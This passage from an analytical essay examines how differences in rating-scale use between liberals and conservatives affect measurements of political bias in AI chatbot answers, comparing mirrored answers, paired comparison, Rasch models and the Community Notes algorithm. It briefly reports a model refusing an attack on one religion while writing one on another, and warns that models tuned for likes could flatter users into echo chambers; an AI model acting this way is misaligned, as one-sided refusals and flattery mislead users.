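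The estimated offset is −0.01 in both comparisons, meaning that conservatives rate answers 0.01 lower than liberals who approve of them equally. There is also no sign of a stretch, because both groups' scores fall by 0.27 from the answer that argues for their side to the one that argues against it.

The equal falls also make it less likely that higher pay attracted careless participants to the conservative sample. Careless participants give similar ratings to everything, which would make the conservatives' average fall smaller. If a tenth of the conservatives had answered without reading, a fall of 0.27 would have shrunk to about 0.24.

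An estimate this small is sensitive to rounding. Each published score could be off by 0.005, so either difference in the table could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0. Averaging the published gaps for the two kinds of single-side answer (0.26 and −0.28) narrows the range to between −0.015 and −0.005. Sampling error is larger. With about 1,860 readers a side for each kind of answer and a standard deviation of 0.3 in the ratings, the average has a margin of error of about 0.014.

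Given both, conservatives could be rating answers up to 0.03 lower than liberals or up to 0.01 higher. For GPT's default to look more equal than the balanced answer, the offset would have to reach 0.065, more than twice 0.03.

### What a constant offset leaves unexplained

A constant offset can't explain why GPT's default answer has a gap of −0.12 while Grok's default and the balanced answer have gaps of −0.01. If scale use explained all of GPT's gap, the other two answers would have a true gap of 0.11 in conservatives' favour.

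Adding 0.12 to the conservative scores would also give odd results for the single-side answers. Conservatives would score 0.86 for their own side's case and 0.59 for the opposing one, compared with 0.75 and 0.48 among liberals. They would have to like AI answers much more than liberals do, but rate them so much more strictly that the two groups' measured scores came out about the same.

The table shows the gaps after subtracting an offset of −0.01. The last two columns rescale each side's scores so that the opposing side's case is 0 and its own case is 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule compares these shares.

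| Answer | Published gap | Gap without the offset | Conservative side, rescaled | Liberal side, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Grok, default | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Claude, default | −0.06 | −0.05 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gemini, default | −0.07 | −0.06 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Llama, default | −0.10 | −0.09 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| GPT, default | −0.12 | −0.11 | 0.48 | 0.89 |

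On this evidence, nearly all of GPT's gap is a real difference in approval. On the range from a group's rating of the opposing side's case to its rating of its own side's case, liberals place GPT's default answers most of the way up, and conservatives place them only about halfway. Switching to the balanced answer would raise conservatives' approval by 0.30 of their range and lower liberals' approval by 0.11 of theirs.

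Grok's default treats the two sides equally on average, but approval from both is about halfway up the scale. Among the four defaults that lean liberal, Claude's comes closest to treating the sides equally.

The exact ties in the table are partly luck. Rounding alone could put each of the balanced answer's rescaled scores anywhere from 0.74 to 0.81. GPT's gap is more robust to rounding, since its rescaled scores would differ by at least 0.33 even if every rounding error had exaggerated the difference.

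### Are the two answers really mirror images?

The estimate assumes that the liberal and conservative answers deserve equal approval from their own sides and equal disapproval from the opposing sides. This is a version of vignette equivalence, and it could be false if GPT-5.4 argues better for one side.

How much damage that would do depends on what "better" means. Let $a$ be the offset. Let $g$ be the advantage of the liberal answers in qualities that both sides reward, such as clarity. Let $p$ be their advantage in partisan force, which raises approval by $p$ on the side they argue for and lowers it by $p$ on the other. The differences between conservative and liberal scores are then

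$$a-g-p=-0.01\quad\text{(own case)}$$

$$a+g-p=-0.01\quad\text{(opposing case)}$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $g=0$, so better writing on one side can't be hiding an offset, because it would have pushed the two differences apart. But partisan force affects both differences in the same way, which leaves $a=p-0.01$, so an offset could go unnoticed if one side's answers were more forceful.

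| More forceful answers | $p$ | Offset, $a$ | Real gap for GPT's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side's | 0 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| The liberal side's | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.16 |
| The conservative side's | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

The conservative answers would need an advantage of 0.055 in partisan force to hide an offset of −0.065. That advantage is about a fifth of the distance between each side's two scores. Ratings of the balanced answer can't rule this out, because GPT-5.4 made that answer from shortened versions of the same two texts, and a more forceful conservative paragraph would again make up for stricter conservative ratings.

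Language models probably don't write perfectly matched arguments. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests to praise and to criticize opposed subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. A judge model then checked for 38 rhetorical techniques that might make the two answers unequal, such as adding caveats to only one. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for consistency, and the best of the leading models, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4%. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam.

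These scores measure how unequal the answers are, not which side gets the better ones. Phan and colleagues note that judge models have different thresholds for how much asymmetry counts as bias, which is the AI equivalent of a difference in scale use. But the evaluated models ranked in the same order whichever leading model judged them.

PARETO's instructions probably prevented the most obvious inequalities between the two answers. They required both answers to have the same length, format and declarative tone, and to omit disclaimers about having no personal opinions. This left little room for GPT-5.4 to refuse or hedge on only one side, but it could still have given one side stronger arguments.

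Persuasion experiments don't show which side that would be. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), chatbots argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, or against a $15 minimum wage. GPT-4.1 increased support for the liberal position on tuition by 19 percentage points and for the conservative position on wages by 12. But the issues differed, and people may simply have been easier to persuade about tuition.

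*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite pattern. Talking to a model with explicit conservative instructions multiplied the odds that people would side with conservatives by 2.16. Liberal instructions multiplied the odds of siding with liberals by about 1.5 (own calculation from the published ratio), although the margins of error overlap.

Persuasiveness also differs from partisan force. The argument most likely to win over an opponent may be a mild one that committed supporters find disappointing. These experiments give us reason to doubt the assumption of perfect mirror images, but they don't show in which direction to correct the offset.

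### Could large offsets on single issues cancel out?

Conservatives could rate more strictly on some issues and more generously on others and still have an average offset of −0.01. Those differences could change the winning answers on those issues.

The published figures allow a rough check. For each kind of answer, the team reported the average, over the 20 issues, of whichever side's score was lower. On any one issue, the size of the gap is

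$$|s_C-s_L|=s_C+s_L-2\min(s_C,s_L)$$

where $s_C$ and $s_L$ are the conservative and liberal scores. Averaging over the issues gives the typical size of the gap regardless of its direction. For Grok's default this is 0.60 + 0.61 − 2 × 0.56, or 0.09, even though its average gap is only −0.01. For the balanced answer it is 0.68 + 0.69 − 2 × 0.67, or 0.03. Chance alone would produce gaps of about 0.03 with 93 readers on each side and a standard deviation of 0.25.

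If conservatives rated everything about deportation more strictly, for example, that strictness should affect their ratings of the balanced answers on deportation as much as their ratings of Grok's. The balanced answers' gaps are small on most issues, so large differences in strictness on single issues are unlikely unless differences in the texts happen to cancel them. The changes in Grok's gap from one issue to another probably come from what it wrote.

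Rounding means that the balanced answer's figure could be as high as 0.05, however, so moderate offsets on a few issues are still possible.

### What else the estimate could miss

The mirrored answers can't distinguish scale use from a general attitude to AI. Suppose conservatives really approve of all AI answers 0.05 less than liberals do, but give ratings 0.04 higher for the same level of approval. The mirrored scores would again differ by −0.01. Correcting only for scale use would then widen GPT's gap from −0.12 to −0.16.

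Participants' comments suggest that such distrust was not a common reason for low ratings. An AI system classified the comments and found general distrust of AI in 13% of cases where people disliked a default answer, or about 1% of all ratings of default answers. Distrust could still lower ratings slightly without anyone mentioning it, and the published figures don't show whether it was more common on one side.

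The estimate also applies only to people who sign up for paid online research. Conservatives who deeply distrust AI or universities may be less likely to join than other conservatives. Regular participants get a lot of practice choosing between "agree" and "strongly agree", which might lead them to use the scale more uniformly than the public does. A survey of a representative sample could therefore find a different offset and different gaps.

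The study's demographic controls don't solve this problem. The regression adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, student status and employment, and almost none of these made a detectable difference to approval. That slightly eases the concern about scale use related to age or sex. But the regression estimated a separate average for each side's ratings of each kind of answer, so any rating habit common to one side became part of that average. It also didn't adjust for education, which is related to response styles.

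### Checks that the public data allow

The simplest check is to calculate the offset for each issue by averaging the two differences between the sides, as in the first table. Each estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.06, so the spread of the 20 estimates would be more useful than any single one. If the offset were the same for every issue, sampling error would give the estimates a standard deviation of about 0.03. A much wider spread would mean that the offset or the quality of the mirroring varied by issue.

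Researchers could also compare issues by which side supports the policy. Liberals support it on 13 of the 20 issues, including the carbon tax and student debt relief, and conservatives on the other seven, including the death penalty and school vouchers. If GPT-5.4 writes more forceful arguments for policies than against them, the liberal answers have an overall advantage.

If the estimated offset were −0.03 on the 13 issues and 0.03 on the seven, the average over all 20 would still be about −0.01. But the natural explanation would be that supporting arguments have an advantage of 0.03 in partisan force and that the real offset is zero. This check would not reveal a model that argued more forcefully for conservatives on every issue.

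Repeating the estimate for all seven statements would help separate scale use from distrust of AI. The reverse-worded statement could show whether one side agrees more readily with statements in general. If distrust is at work, the difference between the sides should be largest for "I can trust this AI".

Comparing the full distribution of answers would be a stricter test than comparing averages. If the single-side answers are mirror images and both sides use the scale alike, the percentages in all five categories should match, both for people reading their own side's case and for people reading the opposing one. Suppose instead that 30% of liberals but 25% of conservatives strongly agreed with the approval statement after reading their own side's case. In the threshold model, with the same bell curve of approval on each side, the conservatives' highest threshold would be 0.15 standard deviations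 higher. Researchers could then check whether answers to the opposing case gave the same difference in thresholds. With 1,860 readers a side, the margin of error on the difference in percentages would be about 3 points.

The most informative check would use people who take the liberal side on some issues and the conservative side on others, as most participants did. For example, a woman might oppose the death penalty (the liberal side), favour school vouchers (the conservative side), and rate everything 0.10 lower than other people would. Her ratings on both issues would be lower by the same amount, so the difference between them would not change.

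A regression with a separate constant for each participant applies this comparison to the whole sample. It would also need a constant for each issue, since some topics get higher ratings than others. If the survey chose among the eight kinds of answer with equal probability, only about 8% of participants would have read GPT's default more than once. But the regression could estimate how strict each participant is from their ratings of other answers.

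This method would remove general distrust of AI along with scale use, so it would show how far the sides disagree about the answers themselves. It would rely on people with mixed views, who may react less strongly than committed partisans. It would also miss rating habits that vary by issue, such as someone rating more strictly whenever they hold the conservative position.

If the mirrored answers give the right offset, the correction should change GPT's gap of −0.12 by only about 0.01. If the gap shrank to −0.05, the matching scores for the mirrored answers would probably be a coincidence in which more forceful conservative arguments hid conservatives' stricter ratings.

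## Which rating methods avoid the need for a common scale?

The estimate from mirrored answers relies on the assumption that GPT-5.4 argued equally well for both sides. Other methods don't need that assumption. Some collect judgments that don't depend on how strictly a person rates, and others estimate each person's strictness and remove it. Most of these methods don't preserve the level of approval, which is needed to calculate maximum equal approval.

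### Choosing between two answers

In a paired comparison, people read two answers to the same question and pick one. A lenient rater might score the answers at 0.75 and 0.50, and a strict rater who feels the same might score them at 0.50 and 0.25, but both would pick the first. A habit of choosing extreme categories doesn't affect the choice either, because it doesn't change which answer a person likes better.

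The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns many such choices into scores. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the scores of two answers among the members of one side, the chance that a member picks A is

$$\Pr(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}}$$

If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, 73% of people pick A. Adding 5 to every score changes none of these percentages, so the scores have no fixed zero point. Conservatives who loved all the answers and conservatives who hated them all could make the same choices.

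The units can't safely be compared between sides either, because the model's estimate of each lead depends on how consistently people choose. If a third of conservatives picked at random, the 73% would fall to 65% and the lead from 1 to 0.64, even though the attentive conservatives felt just as strongly as before (own calculation). Choices also give a faint preference the same weight as a strong one, so an answer that 60% of a side slightly prefers beats one that the other 40% greatly prefers.

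Paired comparison can rank the answers separately for each side, which is enough to find the Pareto frontier. It can't identify the answer on the frontier that both sides approve of equally. Raters also have to read more, since eight answers to a question make 28 pairs.

### What Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked

In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used paired comparison to measure how Americans perceive AI models. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans then compared the answers two at a time without knowing which model had written them. Each person made 18 comparisons, for a total of 180,126. Spread evenly, that would be about 22 comparisons for each pair of models on each question (own calculation).

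In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer explained that respondents said which of the two answers was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias. Hall's *AI’s Political Architecture* adds that the researchers scored each model by averaging these evaluations. A person's strictness doesn't affect which answer they pick as more biased, but it does affect whether they call an answer biased at all, because they have to compare it with their own idea of an unbiased one.

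*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats in models from seven, though Republicans thought the slant was stronger. OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17, and people saw it as leaning towards Democrats on 27 topics and towards neither party on the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02 and was seen as leaning towards Democrats on six topics, Republicans on three and neither on 21.

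The difference in strength between the parties could come partly from how each uses the scale. Suppose Democrats and Republicans perceive the same mild left slant in an answer, with a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 1. Democrats call the answer biased only if they perceive a slant beyond 1 in either direction, while Republicans do so beyond 0.5. If "left" counts as −1, "right" as 1 and "not biased" as 0, Democrats' average is −0.15 and Republicans' is −0.21 (own calculation).

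The agreement about direction is harder to explain by the hostile media effect, which would lead Democrats to see a slant towards Republicans, but they mostly reported the opposite. Comparisons within a party are also fairly safe. When the researchers told models to be neutral, users found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and a fixed habit of seeing bias would have affected the ratings before and after the change equally.

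In a later run, on models released by late summer 2025, Hall and his colleagues found that people saw Grok as the most left-leaning of the major models. In PARETO, however, Grok's default answers had the most equal approval of any default. A constant offset can't reconcile the two results, because it would leave the order of the models unchanged. Other possible explanations are that PARETO tested a newer Grok, used more charged questions, and measured approval instead of slant. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal to answer may have no slant and still win little approval.

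### Subtracting each person's average

Researchers who already have ratings can compare each rating with the same person's other ratings. The simplest way is to subtract each person's average from each of their ratings, which statisticians call centring. In this invented example, three people rate the same three answers.

| Rater | Approval and scale use | Ratings | Average | Centred ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
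| Ann | Likes the answers and rates normally | 1, 0.75, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25, 0, −0.25 |
| Ben | Likes them as much as Ann does, but ticks one category lower | 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0, −0.25 |
| Cara | Rates normally, but likes every answer less | 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0, −0.25 |

Centring makes Ben's ratings match Ann's, which is correct. But it also makes Cara's match Ann's, which erases her real disapproval of everything she read. If most conservatives were like Cara, a biased set of AI answers would appear neutral on average.

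PARETO's default answers show how much this can matter. If every participant had rated every answer, centring would amount to subtracting the average gap from each gap (own calculation).

| Default answer | Published gap | Centred on the five defaults | Centred on all eight kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gemini | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| GPT | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
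| Grok | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Llama | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Centring moves the zero to the average of the tested answers. When only the five defaults are tested, Gemini's looks perfectly neutral and Grok's looks conservative. When the three kinds of answer that GPT wrote to order are added, Claude's default looks the most neutral instead. The distance between any two models is the same in every column, so centring preserves the conclusion that GPT's default leans 0.11 further towards liberals than Grok's.

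Standardising centres each person's ratings and then divides them by their standard deviation. This removes a stretch as well as an offset, but it also makes someone who barely distinguishes between the answers look as opinionated as someone who loves one and hates another. It can't be applied to a person who ticks "agree" every time, because their standard deviation is zero.

Both methods need many ratings per person. With only four each, as in PARETO, the result depends heavily on which answers a person read. Suppose two people both rate GPT's default answer 0.5. One also read three answers arguing against her and gave each 0.25, so her centred rating of the default is 0.19. The other read three answers that took his side and gave each 0.75, so his is −0.19. The regression with a constant for each participant avoids this problem because it accounts for which answers each person read.

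### Estimating how strict each rater is

Exam boards have long had to compare essays marked by different examiners, some of whom are harsher than others. One solution is the many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, which estimates the examiners' severity together with the quality of the essays. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a version equivalent to

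$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}=\theta_n-(v_j+d_i+\tau_k)$$

In PARETO, $P_k$ would be the probability that participant $j$ chooses category $k$ when rating answer $n$ on statement $i$, and $P_{k-1}$ the probability of choosing the category below. $\theta_n$ is the approval the answer attracts, $d_i$ is how hard the statement is to agree with, $v_j$ is the participant's severity, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for moving up to category $k$. If a participant with a severity of 0 is 2.7 times as likely to tick "agree" as "neither", a participant with a severity of 1 rating the same answer on the same statement is equally likely to tick "agree" or "neither".

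Severity moves all of a person's thresholds by the same amount, so it can represent a tendency to rate everything higher or lower. The model gives everyone the same spacing between thresholds, so it has no term for a habit of choosing extreme answers.

Researchers at Berkeley applied this approach to hate speech. Their corpus contains 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 people rated on ten questions ranging from general sentiment to calls for genocide. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) argues that raters of very different severity should disagree about the same comment, and that each rater's consistency is what matters. Projects of this kind usually judge their data by how often raters agree.

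In August 2026, Sachdeva and Boudol used the corpus to place nine AI models on the human scale. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated only the models' severities and thresholds. All nine models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median human. In a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe, meaning slower to flag a comment (a correlation of 0.52).

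A single severity figure did not fully describe each model. Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether each model's severity changed with the question and found significant changes in 30 of 90 cases. In 82 of 126 cases, severity changed with the group a comment targeted. Every model flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its general severity would predict. If people's severity also varies by topic, a participant in PARETO might be strict about answers on deportation and lenient about answers on school vouchers, and a single severity figure for that person would be wrong for both topics.

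### What the raters must have in common

No model can separate a rater's severity from the quality of the answers unless raters overlap in what they score. Suppose one person scores answers A and B at 0.75, and another scores answers C and D at 0.50. The second person may be stricter, or C and D may be worse. If they also score answer E at 0.75 and 0.50 respectively, the model can attribute the difference to severity and estimate that all the answers are equally good. The overlap can be indirect, through a third person who shares one answer with each of them. The hate speech project built its scale on 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 ratings.

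This reasoning depends on E being equally good for both people. That is plausible for an exam essay, but political answers appeal more to one side than the other, so each answer needs a separate $\theta$ for each side. The old ambiguity then returns, because adding the same amount to every answer's $\theta$ for conservatives and to every conservative's severity leaves all the predicted ratings unchanged.

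To break the tie, researchers have to assume that at least one answer appeals equally to both sides. Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) pose the same problem when researchers choose anchors. Sachdeva and Boudol made such an assumption to compare a scale built only from AI ratings with the human one: they treated the question about sentiment as equally difficult on both. In PARETO's averages, the choice of anchor changes the conclusion (own calculation).

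| Answer assumed to appeal equally | Implied offset | GPT's default, corrected gap | Balanced answer, corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's default | −0.01 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Claude's default | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT's default | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Leaving the sides out of the model doesn't avoid the choice. With only one $\theta$ per answer, any general difference between the sides is counted as a difference in severity, so conservatives who disliked the answers would be classed as strict raters. This is a more sophisticated form of centring, and it also can't distinguish dislike from strictness.

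### The rater term in Community Notes

The social network X runs a model of this kind at a much larger scale. Its Community Notes programme lets users write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful or not. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the original algorithm, which predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

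Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and $i_u$ is the user's leniency, which *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) defines as the tendency to mark notes as helpful regardless of their content. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The term $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness beyond what leniency and shared views can explain. X publishes a note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40, a threshold that *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still uses in its replication. The algorithm infers viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, so users don't have to be labeled liberal or conservative. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X's official version still uses a single dimension.

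In a simplified case, liberals are at $f_u=1$ and conservatives at $f_u=-1$, with equal average leniency. Their predicted ratings are $\mu+i_n+f_n$ and $\mu+i_n-f_n$, and the midpoint is $\mu+i_n$. A note that scores 0.7 with both camps therefore has the same $i_n$ as one that scores 0.9 with liberals and 0.5 with conservatives (own calculation). The algorithm gives the camps equal weight, but it rewards high combined approval rather than equal approval.

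If conservatives rated every note 0.1 lower out of strictness, $i_n$ would not change, and neither would the ranking of notes. But the model can't identify the source of this offset, because it would predict identical ratings if conservatives were less lenient or if every note leaned 0.05 further towards liberals. Wojcik and colleagues penalised large values of $i_u$ and $i_n$ five times as heavily as large values of $f_u$ and $f_n$, so that one camp's enthusiasm wouldn't be enough to make a note look helpful. This penalty also makes the model more likely to fit strictness as a lean in the notes.

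In a survey of Twitter users, nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes somewhat or extremely helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. For scale use alone to explain this gap in the threshold model, Republicans' threshold for "helpful" would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations higher, compared with half a standard deviation for GPT's gap in PARETO (own calculation). Republicans probably did find the notes less helpful. But in an earlier survey wave, the algorithm improved on its baselines by about three percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. Each gain is measured within one party, so a fixed difference in strictness between the parties doesn't affect its direction.

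The method needs a lot of data. Wojcik and colleagues dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and users who had rated fewer than ten notes, because they could not otherwise estimate some of the model's terms. PARETO's participants gave only four answers each, so the same standard would have excluded all of them.

### Watching what people do

Measuring behaviour avoids rating scales. A company could record whether liberals and conservatives come back to an assistant, or which of several assistants they choose. PARETO's statement about using the AI system again is no substitute for these records, because people rated it on the same scale as the approval statement.

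People choose an assistant for many reasons unrelated to politics, such as its price, its skill at writing code or its place on their phone. Its reputation also affects their choice. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message that the model was biased against their party. The message reduced their trust in AI and their willingness to use it, and made the conversation 28% less effective at correcting the misconception. If conservatives abandon a chatbot because a politician called it "woke", its usage will fall regardless of how it answers.

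Even reactions to a single answer are hard to interpret. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told Fox Business that "like" buttons are a cruder signal than questions about slant, because a like doesn't show whether slant had anything to do with it. They also warned that models tuned to win likes could create echo chambers. Measuring neutrality by continued use has the same weakness, since people may return most often to an assistant that agrees with them.

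Losing dissatisfied users also distorts the average rating. Suppose 60 of 100 conservatives would score an assistant at 0.7 and the other 40 at 0.3, for an average of 0.54. If the 40 stop using it, the average among the remaining users rises to 0.70, even though the assistant's answers haven't changed.

Random assignment removes many of these problems. A company could randomly give each user one of two versions of an assistant that differ only in how they answer political questions, then compare return rates within each side. Twitter ran a similar experiment on Community Notes and found that people who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or repost it. But comparing the sides still requires a choice of units. If a new version raises the share of users who return from 40% to 50% among conservatives and from 60% to 70% among liberals, both shares rise by ten percentage points,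 but the conservative share grows by 25% and the liberal share by 17%.

### Which method supports which verdict

| Method | Main assumption | Verdict it supports | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two answers | People judge both answers by the same standard | Which answers are on the Pareto frontier | Whether either side approves of any answer |
| Choosing the more biased answer and giving its direction | For comparing parties, "not biased" means the same to both | Which models each party sees as more slanted | Whether people approve of the answers |
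| Centring each person's ratings | Strictness is the same for every answer a person rates | Which answers lean further than others | Any general dislike of the whole set |
| Standardising each person's ratings | As for centring, and the spread of ratings reflects scale use alone | Which answers each side prefers, relative to its usual spread | How strongly people feel |
| Many-facet Rasch model | Raters overlap, and some answers appeal equally to both sides | Equal approval, if the anchor answers are sound | Habits such as extreme answering |
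| Community Notes algorithm | One scale of viewpoints, and constant leniency | Which notes have the most combined approval across camps | Whether the camps approve equally |
| Return rates after random assignment | The versions differ only in their political answers | Which version keeps more users on each side | Why people return |
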